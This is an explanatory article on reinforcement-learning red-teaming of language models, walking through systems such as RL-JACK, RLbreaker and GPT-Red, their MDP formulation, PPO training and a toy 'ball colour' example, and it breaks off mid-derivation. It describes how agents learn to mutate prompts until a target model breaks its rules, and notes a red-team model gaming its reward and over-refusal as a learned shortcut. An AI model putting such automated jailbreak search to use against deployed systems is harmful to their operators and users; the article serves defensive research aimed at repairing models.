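# Reinforcement learning for red-teaming when the states are natural-language prompts

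## What does it mean to red-team a language model with reinforcement learning?

Red-teaming a language model, called the target model, means looking for inputs that make it misbehave so that its developers can fix the weakness. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number that scores the result, and shifts towards the actions that earn higher numbers. Applied to red-teaming, this produces a program that gets better at finding bad inputs the more it searches. In many such systems, the program edits a prompt (the text a user sends to the model) step by step until the target model breaks a rule or the program runs out of attempts.

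### Why developers automate the search

Microsoft took down a chatbot called Tay after users provoked it into sending racist and sexually charged tweets to more than 50,000 followers. The company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but missed this one. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, took the case as a warning about handwritten tests. Annotators are expensive, so the tests are few, and they cover only what the annotators thought of. Perez and colleagues instead had a language model write half a million questions for a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, and a classifier flagged 18,444 of the replies as offensive. Of the 100 noun phrases most strongly associated with offensive replies, 37 never appeared in a comparison set that paid human adversaries had helped to write. However, 36% of the human testers' questions were themselves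 offensive, compared with at most 19% of the machine-written ones, so the two approaches were probably finding different failures.

The original argument for automating red-teaming was cost. A newer argument is that developers now train models on the failures they find, so they need many of them. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe the automated red-teamer that OpenAI uses on its own models and note that existing collections of attacks are small. A model trained on a small collection learns to resist the patterns in it but remains vulnerable to other attacks.

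In this literature, misbehaviour is whatever the developer's rules forbid, and those rules vary more than the word "safety" suggests. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) presents a red-team model that takes a plain-language description of its goal, including goals that ordinary content filters do not cover and that the model was not trained on.

### How a found prompt becomes a repair

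Developers can address some failures without retraining the current model. Perez and colleagues traced one offensive joke to 546 copies in the chatbot's training text, and its developers could delete those copies before training the next version.

Usually, however, the developers train the target model again. As Chen, Nie and colleagues explain in *RL-JACK* (2024), safety training fine-tunes a model on requests it should decline, each paired with a human-written refusal. A prompt that gets past this training is a case the examples did not cover. Developers can add the prompt to the examples, along with the refusal they wanted, and repeat the training. They can also train the target model with reinforcement learning, where it writes its own reply to the prompt and earns a reward if the reply follows the rule.

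This can go wrong because a model that refuses everything breaks no rules. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) name over-refusal as one of the shortcuts models learn when trained to put a high-ranking instruction above a conflicting one. They designed their training set to avoid such shortcuts and generated new adversarial examples during training. GPT-5-Mini's average robustness over 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, its unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, and its helpfulness on general safety evaluations improved. Wallace and colleagues guard against the same shortcut by rewarding the model under attack both for resisting and for finishing its original task.

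In the largest published effort of this kind, OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red. It kept some attacks and settings out of the training, and GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each held-out group and 89% in the best case. When GPT-Red made new attacks in held-out scenarios, they succeeded less than 4% of the time on average. These are OpenAI's own measurements, and some of the resistance may come from familiarity, since GPT-Red also produced the training attacks. GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack in a separate set by human red-teamers, where familiarity is less of a concern.

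Attack success rate needs a definition wherever it appears, but in its basic sense it is the share of test requests on which a judge finds that the target model broke its rules. It depends heavily on how many tries the attacker gets per request. If each independent attempt has a 4% chance of success, an attacker with fifty attempts has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

The search also has to continue after a model is trained on the prompts it found, because a new search can find others that work. In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) gave models a deliberately trivial rule, never to output the word "purple". Training on adversarial prompts protected the models against further prompts from the same search, but when the researchers reran the search on the retrained models, it found new prompts that worked.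 The models were small and are now old, but the finding is still a reason to use a searcher that can adapt to each new version of the target, which a fixed list of prompts cannot do.

### The learning problem, with a ball

For an example as simple as the purple rule, suppose a developer tells a target model that a ball is red and instructs it never to name the ball's colour. The test request is "What colour is the ball?" The judge is a few lines of code that look for the word "red" in the reply. The code matches only the whole word, because otherwise "bored" would count as a failure.

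The **agent** is the learner that chooses what to try next. It only has to send prompts to the target model and see how the replies score, so it needs no access to the model's internal workings. The **state** is what the agent sees before it chooses, which here is the current prompt. The **actions** are the choices available to it, which here are to reword, lengthen, or shorten the prompt. The agent only picks the action, and a second language model, the **helper model**, writes the new prompt.

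One run might go as follows.

1. The state is "What colour is the ball?" The agent picks "reword", and the helper model returns "Which colour does the ball have?" The target model declines to answer, and the agent receives 0.
2. The state is now "Which colour does the ball have?" The agent picks "lengthen", and the helper model returns "Which colour does the ball on the table have?" This time the target model names the colour. The agent receives 1, and the run stops.

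Each step from one state to the next is a **transition**. The number the agent receives is the **reward**. A run from the first prompt to success or the step limit is an **episode**. The agent's **policy** is the rule that gives each action a probability in each state. For example, given the original question, an untrained agent might choose each of the three changes a third of the time, while a trained one might lengthen the prompt 80% of the time.

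A **Markov decision process**, or MDP, packs these parts into one formal object, usually written $(S, A, T, R, \gamma)$. $S$ is the set of states, $A$ the set of actions, $T$ the rule for transitions and $R$ the rule for rewards. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent tries to maximise the expected value of

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

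over an episode. With $\gamma = 0.9$, success on the second step is worth 0.9 and success on the fifth about 0.66, so the agent has a reason to be quick.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The ball example meets this assumption because the helper model receives only the current prompt and the chosen change. The outcome can still be random, since the helper model may reword the same sentence differently each time. If the helper model also read the target's earlier refusals, the current prompt would no longer be a complete state, and the designer would have to include those refusals in the state.

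Genetic algorithms, which earlier systems used, can also run such a search. They change prompts and keep the promising ones, but they pick each change at random. A reinforcement learning agent can learn which changes tend to help for a given prompt. Chen, Nie and colleagues made this argument for RLbreaker, the system they presented in *When LLM Meets DRL* (2024).

### Turning text into numbers

An agent of this kind is a neural network, which computes with numbers, so the prompt must first be converted into numbers. A text encoder is a model that converts a text into an **embedding**, a long list of numbers that can be treated as a point in space. Developers train encoders so that texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. RLbreaker's agent receives the prompt only as an embedding, which a ready-made encoder computes.

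The common measure of closeness between two embeddings $u$ and $v$ is **cosine similarity**, the cosine of the angle between the arrows:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In an invented example with only two numbers per embedding, if "What colour is the ball?" is (3, 4) and "Which colour does the ball have?" is (4, 3), their similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. If "When does the train leave?" is (4, −3), its similarity to the first question is 0. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but the formula is the same. Cosine similarity can measure how far a prompt moved in one step. RL-JACK and RLbreaker also use it to compute the reward, by comparing the target model's reply with a reference answer.

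### How the agent improves

Most of these systems train the agent with a **policy-gradient method**. The agent plays many episodes under its current policy. The method then adjusts the network so that actions which led to more reward than usual become more probable and actions which led to less become rarer. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the standard estimate of the direction in which to adjust:

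$$g \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $N$ is the number of recorded steps, $\theta$ is the network's adjustable parameters, and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy gives to action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. The gradient term is the change in parameters that would make the action more likely. The advantage $A_t$ estimates how much better the action did than the agent's average from that state, and it sets the sign and size of the change. If the agent lengthens the original ball question half the time and rewords it half the time, and lengthening earns 0.6 on average and rewording 0.3, the overall average is 0.45. Lengthening then has an advantage of 0.15 and rewording of −0.15, so the next update shifts probability from rewording to lengthening.

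Two versions recur in red-teaming:

- **PPO** (proximal policy optimisation), from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), removes the incentive to change the policy very much in a single update, which keeps a few lucky episodes from wrecking it.
- **GRPO** (group relative policy optimisation), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does without the second network that PPO uses to estimate the average, and scores each attempt against a group of other attempts at the same prompt.

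RL-JACK and RLbreaker both use adapted forms of PPO. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) applies GRPO to red-teaming.

An agent maximises the reward it gets, which may differ from what its designers hoped for. Perez and colleagues used a policy-gradient method called A2C to train a language model that wrote test questions for a chatbot. Questions from the untrained model drew offensive replies 3.7% of the time. After training, the figure passed 40%, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible". The model had learned to repeat one type of question that worked, about what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. The researchers penalised the model for drifting too far from its original way of writing, and this result came from the weakest penalty they tried. Further versions of the same question add little for developers who want to repair many weaknesses.

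### Three things a text state can be

The agent in that 2022 experiment, an early landmark for reinforcement learning in red-teaming, wrote each question from scratch instead of revising an earlier prompt in light of the reply. In June 2024, RL-JACK and RLbreaker, from overlapping teams at Purdue University and the University of California, Santa Barbara, made the complete prompt the state. RL-JACK's agent chooses among ten actions and RLbreaker's among five, and both stop after at most five steps. A year later, *There are Levels to It* (Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham, 2025) made the state an entire conversation.

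| State | One action | What survives into the next state | With the ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| A half-written prompt | Add one token (a word or part of a word) | All of the old text | "What colour is the" becomes "What colour is the ball" |
| A complete prompt | Choose a kind of change for the helper model to make | Whatever the helper model keeps | "What colour is the ball?" becomes "Which colour does the ball have?" |
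| A conversation | Send another message, to which the target model replies | All earlier messages | A question and a refusal gain a second question and a second reply |

A single system can combine these. In Belaire and colleagues' design, an upper policy reads the conversation and picks a general approach for the next message, and a lower policy then writes that message token by token.

The target model's role also depends on the choice of state. If the state is a conversation, the target model's reply becomes part of the next state, so the target model helps determine the transition. When the state is a prompt being revised, as in RL-JACK, the reply affects the reward and can end the episode, but the helper model determines what the agent sees next.

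This gives the helper model unusual influence over how one state leads to the next. A half-written prompt or a conversation grows only by addition, so each state contains the whole of the previous one. When the states are complete prompts, a new state need not contain the previous one. The helper model may return nearly the same sentence when asked for a small rewording, but when asked for a new setting for the question, it may return a page that shares hardly a word with the previous prompt.

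## How does the training loop work when the prompt itself is the state?

RL-JACK and RLbreaker both use the loop from the ball example. The agent picks a kind of change, the helper model writes the new prompt, and the target model answers it. Training updates the agent but not the helper or target model.

### One episode with the ball

So far, the judge in the ball example gave 1 for the word "red" and 0 for anything else. RL-JACK and RLbreaker use a graded reward instead: the cosine similarity between the target model's reply and a reference answer, which here could be "The ball is red." In RL-JACK an episode ends when the reward reaches 0.75 or after five steps, whichever comes first. Starting from "What colour is the ball?", an episode with made-up rewards might look like this:

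| Step | Change the agent picks | Prompt the helper model writes | Target model's reply | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Build a new setting | "A shopkeeper is labelling toys. What colour is the ball?" | Declines | 0.60 |
| 1 | Reword | "A shopkeeper is writing labels for toys. Which colour does the ball have?" | Talks about the ball's size | 0.64 |
| 2 | Lengthen | "A shopkeeper is writing labels for toys and has one label left. Which colour does the ball have?" | Names the colour | 0.92 |

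The prompt in each row is the state the agent reads before the next row's choice.

RL-JACK's first state is the bare test request, and its helper model has to carry that request over into each new prompt. RLbreaker places the request inside a surrounding text, and the agent changes only that text. The program then puts the request back in, so its wording stays the same however much the helper model rewrites.

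Both papers use 520 test requests and train on 208 (40%) of them. In each training round, the program runs episodes on a random batch of these requests, stores every transition, and updates the agent. Chen and colleagues also make RL-JACK's helper model return the same text for the same input during training, which removes one source of noise from the rewards.

After training, the agent's parameters are fixed, but it can try more than one prompt per step. At each step of a test episode, RL-JACK's helper model writes five versions of the prompt, and the target model answers all of them. If none succeeds, the program picks one at random as the next state, so a five-step episode can take 25 queries for a single request. RLbreaker can restart from a different surrounding text when an episode fails, and Chen and colleagues set the maximum number of starting texts between 200 and 1,000, depending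 on the target model.

### A small agent on top of a ready-made encoder

RL-JACK's agent has two parts. A pre-trained text encoder turns the prompt into an embedding, and a three-layer classifier turns that into ten scores, one per action. A softmax function converts the scores into probabilities, and the program draws the action from them. Chen and colleagues freeze the encoder and train only the classifier. Its first two layers each map 1,024 numbers to 1,024 numbers and the last maps 1,024 to 10, which makes about 2.1 million adjustable parameters. For comparison, both papers also tried an agent that adds one token at a time, a GPT-2 language model with about 137 million parameters.

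RLbreaker has the same design with five outputs. Its encoder is XLM-RoBERTa in the paper's description of the method but bge-large-en-v1.5 by default in the experiments, so anyone reproducing it should check which one to use.

Freezing the encoder reduces the compute needed for training, but it also limits what the agent can learn. If the encoder gives two prompts nearly the same embedding, the classifier will usually give them nearly the same action probabilities, even if the target model responds to them very differently.

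The agent also never sees the target model's reply. Both papers leave it out of the state because replies are long and would require more computation. At test time, the agent therefore chooses in the same way given the same prompt, whether the target has just refused outright or given half an answer.

### Two sets of actions

Seven of RL-JACK's ten actions build a new setting around the test request, as in step 0 of the ball example. The other three alter the current prompt without specifying a setting. RLbreaker has five general text edits, such as rewording and shortening, which all work from the current text.

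Both designs need changes large enough for five steps to reach a very different prompt, but they also need a short list of actions, because a long one would be hard to learn from. Having the helper model do the writing meets both needs, but it leaves the agent with little control over the result. The agent can choose to change the setting but can't choose the new one.

When RL-JACK takes a new-setting action, the helper model writes the setting from the test request rather than from the current prompt. Switching settings would therefore discard everything the search had built up, so RL-JACK adds a rule for merging the old prompt with the new one.

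### The formal version

Both papers write the problem as the tuple $(S, A, T, R, \gamma)$. $S$ contains the prompts, which the agent sees as embeddings, and $A$ contains the kinds of change it can make to a prompt (ten in one paper, five in the other). The helper model is part of the transition function $T: S \times A \to S$, while the target model and the scoring rule are part of the reward function $R: S \times A \to \mathbb{R}$. Nobody can write down a formula for either function, so the agent learns from sampled episodes without trying to predict the next prompt, an approach called model-free reinforcement learning.

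The tuple is slightly idealised. RL-JACK's helper model behaves differently when the agent picks the same action twice in a row, so the next prompt depends on the previous action as well as the current state. The reward the agent can still collect also depends on the number of steps left, which can't be determined from the prompt.

The return $R_t$ is the same discounted sum of rewards as before, taken from step $t$ onwards. The papers start the sum at $t+1$ because they follow a common convention of numbering each reward by the step after the action. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the ball episode has returns of 1.92 from step 0, 1.47 from step 1 and 0.92 from step 2.

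The graded reward creates an odd incentive. Under the 0-or-1 reward, the agent gained by succeeding early. Under the graded reward, even a refusal earns something, while success ends the episode and stops further rewards. Chen and colleagues report in the RL-JACK paper that a similarity of 0.6 already indicates a refusal. Five refusals at 0.60 give a return of 2.46, more than the successful episode's 1.92. Taken literally, the objective favours failing for five steps over succeeding on the first, unless $\gamma$ is below about 0.35 with these rewards. The trained agents still beat random choice in both papers, plausibly because, among episodes of the same length, those with better answers still earn more.

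### The clipped objective

PPO changes the policy by comparing it with the version that collected the episodes. The comparison is a ratio of probabilities:

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{new}}$ is the policy under adjustment, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ the policy at the time of the episode, $s_t$ the prompt, and $a_t$ the change the agent picked. A ratio of 1.1 means that the new policy is 10% more likely to pick that change for that prompt. Training then maximises

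$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\right)\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the stored steps and $A_t$ is the advantage. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$ with the nearest end of the range.

Suppose the old policy lengthened the prompt 40% of the time and $\epsilon$ is 0.2. If lengthening did well, raising its probability improves the objective only until the probability reaches 48%. If it did badly, lowering the probability helps only down to 32%. The objective takes the smaller of the clipped and unclipped values, so clipping can only remove a gain. If an update has moved a probability in the wrong direction, the objective still counts the full loss, so the next update can correct it.

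The clip matters because PPO reuses each batch of episodes for several updates. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, the unclipped version averaged −0.39 across seven simulated robot tasks, where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. Clipping with $\epsilon = 0.2$ raised the average to 0.82.

### Why both papers drop the value network

PPO normally trains a second network, called the value network or critic, to estimate $V(s)$, the expected return from state $s$. The advantage is then $A_t = R_t - V(s_t)$. RL-JACK and RLbreaker remove $V$ and set $A_t = R_t$.

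Chen and colleagues give two reasons in the RL-JACK paper for not training a second network to estimate $V$: errors in the estimate would bias the training, and the network takes time to train. The first reason is mistaken for this formula, because subtracting any quantity that does not depend on the chosen action leaves the expected direction of the update unchanged, as de Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues (2025) explain in *Learning Without Critics?*. A bad estimate of $V$ can still add noise, which is roughly the objection in the RLbreaker paper.

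Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed in *EVPO* that a critic adds noise, compared with a simple average of the returns, when its errors vary more than the true values of the states do. When they trained a language model to solve Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the critic was worse than the average for roughly the first 150 training steps. Using the average during the early steps made learning faster and steadier.

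RL-JACK and RLbreaker have little data to get past such a phase. Both papers cap each method at 10,000 queries to the target model, including training and testing. At five queries per episode, that allows at most 2,000 full-length training episodes, even if no queries are used for testing.

RLbreaker's own comparison supports the same conclusion. Chen and colleagues trained its agent with and without a value network against Vicuna-7b, a small open model. Mean reward during training was higher and more stable without the value network. The comparison covers only one target model, and the reward measures similarity to the reference answers rather than attack success.

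The comparison also leaves out the middle option of dropping the network and subtracting an average. GRPO does this, as does Pan and colleagues' method when its critic is poor. The earlier example, in which lengthening earned 0.6, rewording earned 0.3, and the agent picked each half the time, shows what the average contributes. Under a softmax policy, each draw adds half the advantage to lengthening's score if the agent lengthened and subtracts half the advantage if it reworded.

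| | Agent lengthened | Agent reworded | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average return (0.45) subtracted | +0.075 | +0.075 | +0.075 |
| Nothing subtracted | +0.30 | −0.15 | +0.075 |

The average change is the same with or without the subtraction, but without it, half of the draws push the policy the wrong way. A large batch averages out these errors, but a small one may not.

In the three-step ball episode, the first action gets a weight of 1.92 even though it led to a refusal, while the last action, which broke the rule, gets 0.92. The first weight is higher only because more rewards follow that action. Subtracting a separate average for each step number would correct most of this without a second network. Because similarity scores are nearly always positive here, training also treats every action the agent tries as a good one, and only the clip's upper limit has any effect. Some implementations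 rescale the advantages within each batch, which subtracts their mean, but neither paper's equations include that step.

Evidence from other tasks supports dropping the critic when episodes are this short. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compared PPO with a version of GRPO on two simulated control tasks. When episodes had five actions, GRPO outperformed every version of PPO with batches of at least 4 episodes on one task and at least 16 on the other. When episodes had 200 actions, GRPO needed far larger batches to match PPO, and it never matched some versions.

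It is less clear how much subtracting the average matters. De Oliveira and colleagues included a version of PPO that subtracts nothing, and most of their critic-free versions scored about the same, although subtracting nothing made the results much more variable. PPO with a critic beat all of them except on CartPole, a short balancing task where they suspect they had not tuned PPO well. The agents in these experiments performed control tasks and did not edit text. Still, subtracting an average adds almost no computation, so a third curve showing its effect would have been useful in RLbreaker's comparison.

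### Does the grid argument show that learning beats random choice?

Both papers present the agent as an improvement on genetic search, which picks its changes at random. RLbreaker takes its five edits from GPTFuzzer, an earlier genetic system, so much of the difference between the two systems is in how they choose among the edits.

Both papers support the claim with a calculation about a grid of $n \times n$ cells, one of which contains the goal. A search that visits the cells one by one needs at most $n^2$ visits. A search that guesses at random misses the goal on each guess with probability $1 - 1/n^2$, so its chance of having found it after $m$ guesses is

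$$P = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{n^2}\right)^m$$

Setting $P$ to 0.95 and solving for $m$ gives $m \approx -n^2 \ln 0.05 \approx 3n^2$. On a 10 by 10 grid, the orderly search needs at most 100 visits, while the random search needs 299 for a 95% chance of success. According to the papers, random search takes at least three times as many visits.

The arithmetic is right, but the factor of three arises because the random searcher doesn't record which cells it has tried and keeps repeating them. If it crossed off each cell it tried, it would have a 95% chance of success after 95 guesses and would be certain to succeed by the hundredth, just like the orderly search. "At least" is also wrong, since the factor depends on the chosen level of confidence. For a 50% chance, guessing with repetition takes only about $0.69n^2$ tries.

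More importantly, neither searcher learns anything. The orderly one would follow the same route on the next grid, so it can't show how a policy trained on rewards searches. It is also a poor model of RLbreaker, which keeps no list of visited prompts and can return to one it has tried. The RL-JACK paper calls reinforcement learning a "deterministic" search, but its agent draws each action at random from the policy's probabilities. The RLbreaker paper repeats the calculation and calls the search "guided", which is more accurate.

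Genetic search keeps the prompts that scored well and builds on them, so earlier results affect where it looks next. It also doesn't have to choose edits at random. *TurboFuzzLLM* (2025) describes a mutation-based tester that learns which change to pick, and the pipeline in *AdversaBench* (2026) usually repeats whichever change has worked best so far.

A better toy model would give the actions different chances of success. Suppose one of five edits makes the target model name the ball's colour half the time and the other four never do. Choosing edits at random succeeds on 10% of steps, or in 41% of five-step episodes. An agent that has learned to pick the right edit succeeds in 97% of episodes. If all five edits worked equally well, learning which to pick would gain nothing. Whether training an agent is worthwhile therefore depends on how much the edits differ, whether the agent can tell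 from the prompt's embedding which one to use, and how many queries training takes, since a random searcher could have used those queries on the test requests.

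## Why does rewriting the whole prompt make state transitions discontinuous?

When RL-JACK's agent switches from one setting to another, the helper model starts again from the test request, so the new prompt keeps almost nothing else from the old one. If the request is "What colour is the ball?", a prompt about a shopkeeper labelling toys might be followed by one about a museum guide describing an exhibit, and the two might share only that question.

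RL-JACK treats this jump as a flaw in the learning problem. It calls state continuity critical because continuity ensures "the fundamental assumption of sequential decision-making", and gives this as the reason for merging the old prompt with the new one. It also rejects an agent that adds one token at a time, partly because each step barely changes the prompt. The paper neither defines continuity nor derives its claim about continuity, and whether that claim is true depends on the definition.

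### What a Markov decision process requires

The Markov property doesn't limit how far apart consecutive states can be, and the definition of an MDP doesn't include a distance between states.

A Markov decision process (MDP) does not require small steps between states. For *Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning*, a paper on distances between states, Le Lan, Bellemare and Castro (2021) generated 100 random MDPs, each with 200 states and five actions. For each state and action, they drew the possible next states at random from the whole set, so one step could lead anywhere. These MDPs still have optimal policies, and the researchers compared their approximations with the exact optimal values.

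A full rewrite meets the Markov requirement because the new prompt depends only on the action and the request, which the current prompt contains. The RL-JACK claim is therefore wrong about MDPs in general, though it could still be right about what makes a problem sequential or easy to learn.

### Three properties that the word "continuity" can cover

The property Chen and colleagues describe is a small **step size**, meaning a short distance between one state and the next. For prompts, this could be the edit distance (the fewest characters to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other) or the distance between embeddings. A transition with a small step size is a **smooth transition**.

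Mathematicians usually mean something else by continuity, and reinforcement learning theory often uses a strong form of it. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard definition. A transition function $T$ is **Lipschitz** in the state if there is a finite number $K$ such that

$$d(T(s_1, a),\, T(s_2, a)) \le K\, d(s_1, s_2)$$

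for every pair of states $s_1$ and $s_2$ and every action $a$. The smallest such $K$ is the Lipschitz constant. If the helper model's output is random, the left-hand side compares two distributions of next prompts, using the smallest average distance that any pairing of their outcomes can achieve (the Wasserstein distance). The inequality compares two starting prompts that undergo the same action. It never compares a prompt with its own successor, so it does not measure step size.

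A third property is plain dependence: whether a different current prompt would have led to a different next prompt at all.

Three simple actions show how these properties come apart. The table uses edit distance and holds the test request fixed.

| Action | Step size | Lipschitz constant | Does the next prompt depend on the current one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add "please" at the end | Small | 1 | Yes |
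| Put the whole prompt in capitals | Large | 1 | Yes |
| Write a new setting from the request | Large | 0 | No |

Rewriting "What colour is the ball?" in capitals changes 18 of its 24 characters, so the step is large. But two prompts that differ by one word before capitalization still differ by one word after it.

Limiting how far each action moves a prompt can also bound the Lipschitz constant under some distance measures. If no action moves a prompt by more than $m$, two prompts at distance $\delta$ can end up at most $\delta + 2m$ apart. Different texts are at least one edit apart, so under edit distance the Lipschitz constant is at most $1 + 2m$. Embedding distance gives no such guarantee, because two different prompts can have nearly identical embeddings, and even a small distance between their successors can then be many times the distance between the prompts.

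A full rewrite produces the next prompt $g(q, a)$, where $q$ is the test request and $a$ is the action. This doesn't depend on the current prompt, so two different current prompts with the same request and action lead to the same next prompt. The left-hand side of the inequality is therefore 0, and the transition is continuous in the current prompt, with a Lipschitz constant of 0. Full rewriting is discontinuous only in the sense that consecutive prompts are far apart.

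### Why full rewriting leaves a bandit problem

The missing dependence has a larger consequence than the jump does. The following derivation is not in the RL-JACK paper, but it relies only on the paper's description of the new-setting actions.

Suppose that every action is a full rewrite, that the reward depends only on the new prompt and the target model's reply to it, and that an episode runs for a fixed number of steps even if the target breaks its rule early. Let $\rho(q, a)$ be the average reward for action $a$ on request $q$, and let $V_k(s)$ be the best return the agent can expect from state $s$ with $k$ steps left. Then

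$$V_k(s) = \max_a \left[\rho(q, a) + \gamma V_{k-1}(g(q, a))\right], \qquad V_0 = 0$$

With one step left, the agent picks the action with the highest $\rho(q, a)$. The result is the same in every state, so $V_1$ is a single number for the request. With two steps left, the second term is $\gamma V_1$ whichever action the agent picks, so the best action is again the one with the highest $\rho(q, a)$. The same reasoning extends to any number of steps.

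Suppose that, for the ball question, a shop setting earns an average reward of 0.60, a museum setting 0.65 and a classroom setting 0.80. The agent should then pick the classroom at every step, whatever the current prompt is. Later steps give it more attempts, but the earlier steps don't make those attempts any better.

This is a **bandit problem**, named after slot machines. A learner repeatedly chooses among machines with different average payouts, and its choices don't affect later payouts. Since the best setting may differ between requests, full rewriting is a contextual bandit, in which the learner sees some information (here the request) before it chooses. Zanette and Brunskill (2018) make the same distinction between bandits and MDPs in *Problem Dependent Reinforcement Learning Bounds Which Can Identify Bandit Structure in MDPs*. In their bandits, a mistake reduces only the immediate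 reward, while in an MDP it can lead to a run of poor states. They also assume that the action has no effect on the next state. A full rewrite does determine the next prompt, but this doesn't affect later rewards because the next prompt has no influence on anything after it.

Treating a bandit as an MDP can waste data. Zanette and Brunskill compare the two by regret, the total reward a learner misses by not following the best policy from the start. With $S$ states or contexts, $A$ actions and $T$ steps, known bandit algorithms keep regret to roughly $\sqrt{SAT}$. In MDPs with episodes of $H$ steps, no algorithm can guarantee better than roughly $\sqrt{HSAT}$, which is about 2.2 times larger for five-step episodes. Zanette and Brunskill also show that a suitably designed MDP algorithm can avoid most of this extra regret when the problem turns out to be a bandit. However, their algorithm keeps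 separate counts for every state, and there is no such guarantee for a neural network that takes embeddings as input.

Full rewrites would also add noise to RL-JACK's training. In the three-step ball episode, later rewards contributed 1.32 of the first action's weight of 1.92. If every step had been a full rewrite, the first action could not have affected those rewards, so the 1.32 would be noise. Setting the discount factor $\gamma$ to 0 would remove it.

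### Older results on one-step decisions

Operations researchers knew about problems of this kind long before language models. *Separable Markovian decision problems* (1967), a RAND Corporation paper, treats problems in which the next state is independent of the current one and the cost is the sum of a part for the state and a part for the decision, such as replacing cars and managing inventory. Sobel (1981), in *Myopic Solutions of Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, gave conditions under which the solution of a single-period problem also solves the long-run one. He required the same two properties, and also that the single-period solution can be repeated indefinitely. Köchel (1985), in *A Note on "Myopic Solutions of Markovian Decision Processes and Stochastic Games"*, showed by example that the assumptions needed to be somewhat stronger. The short induction above proves the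 reduction for full rewriting directly, without using Sobel's theorem.

A real helper model's output might depend only weakly on the current prompt. Kantawala (2025) proves in *Epsilon-Optimal Policies for Average-Cost Separable MDPs with Perturbations* that one fixed action is optimal in the fully separable case and nearly optimal when the state has a weak influence, with a loss proportional to that influence. The theorem concerns average reward over an endless run in which every state remains reachable. Neither condition fits a five-step episode with a helper model that always returns the same text for the same input.

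Suppose the current prompt can raise or lower any action's average reward, $\rho$, by at most $\epsilon$. Always choosing the action with the highest $\rho$ then earns at least $\rho - \epsilon$ per step, and no policy can earn more than $\rho + \epsilon$. An agent that ignores the current prompt therefore loses at most $2\epsilon$ per step, or 0.20 over five steps when $\epsilon = 0.02$. If rewards depend only slightly on the old text, the agent gains too little from reading it to make that worthwhile.

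### When the current prompt still helps

Success ends an episode in RL-JACK, which slightly weakens the conclusion. The best action is still the same for every current prompt, because whether an episode ends depends only on the new prompt. But the best action may change with the number of steps left, because the graded reward can make it worth delaying a success until the last step. If the reward were 0 or 1 and each attempt had an independent chance of success, the agent would have no reason to delay and should always pick the setting most likely to succeed.

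A more serious limit is that the agent may not know which setting is best for a request it has never seen. Suppose the shop setting always works on half of the requests and the museum setting always works on the other half, and the agent can't tell the two halves apart. An agent that always picks the shop succeeds on 50% of requests, however many steps it has. An agent that switches to the museum when it sees that the shop has just failed succeeds on all of them within two steps. Once the agent has chosen a setting, the current prompt doesn't affect the next one, but it does show the agent which setting it last tried. A list of every setting already tried would be a better record, and the agent wouldn't have to read a whole prompt to learn one fact.

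RL-JACK also has three actions that edit the current prompt, alongside seven that create a new setting, so it would not be a pure bandit even without merging. Without merging, each full rewrite would erase the earlier edits, and the final prompt would depend only on the last rewrite and the edits after it. If an untrained agent chose among the ten actions at random, there would be about a 1% chance that any wording from its first new prompt, apart from the request, would survive the remaining four steps.

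### What the search loses

Full rewriting discards accumulated progress, and how much that matters depends on the target model. Suppose the target names the ball's colour only when the prompt has two particular features, and each attempt has a 10% chance of including each feature. A full rewrite must include both at once, which has a 1% chance per attempt and about a 5% chance over a five-step episode. A search that keeps each feature once it has found it succeeds in about 17% of episodes.

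If one feature is enough, however, both searches succeed in 41% of episodes, so keeping text has no benefit. It can even hurt, because it preserves both useful phrases and those that make the target refuse. The argument for building on the current prompt therefore holds only if success requires a combination of changes and the search can find them separately.

This is the most defensible reading of the RL-JACK claim. A problem made up entirely of full rewrites isn't sequential in any useful sense, because no step prepares for the next. It becomes sequential when each new prompt depends on the current one, regardless of how much the text changes. For example, an action that put the whole prompt in capitals would make a large jump and still preserve all the progress so far.

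### Can an agent learn more easily from small steps?

Small steps may still make learning easier. An agent trained for a few thousand episodes will rarely see the same prompt twice, so it has to apply what it learned from one prompt to others like it. That works only if similar actions work well on similar prompts.

Asadi and colleagues give conditions under which similar states have similar values. Let $Q(s, a)$ be the best return the agent can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. If $K_R$ and $K_T$ are the Lipschitz constants of the reward and the transition function, then the constant of $Q$ satisfies

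$$K_Q \le \frac{K_R}{1 - \gamma K_T}$$

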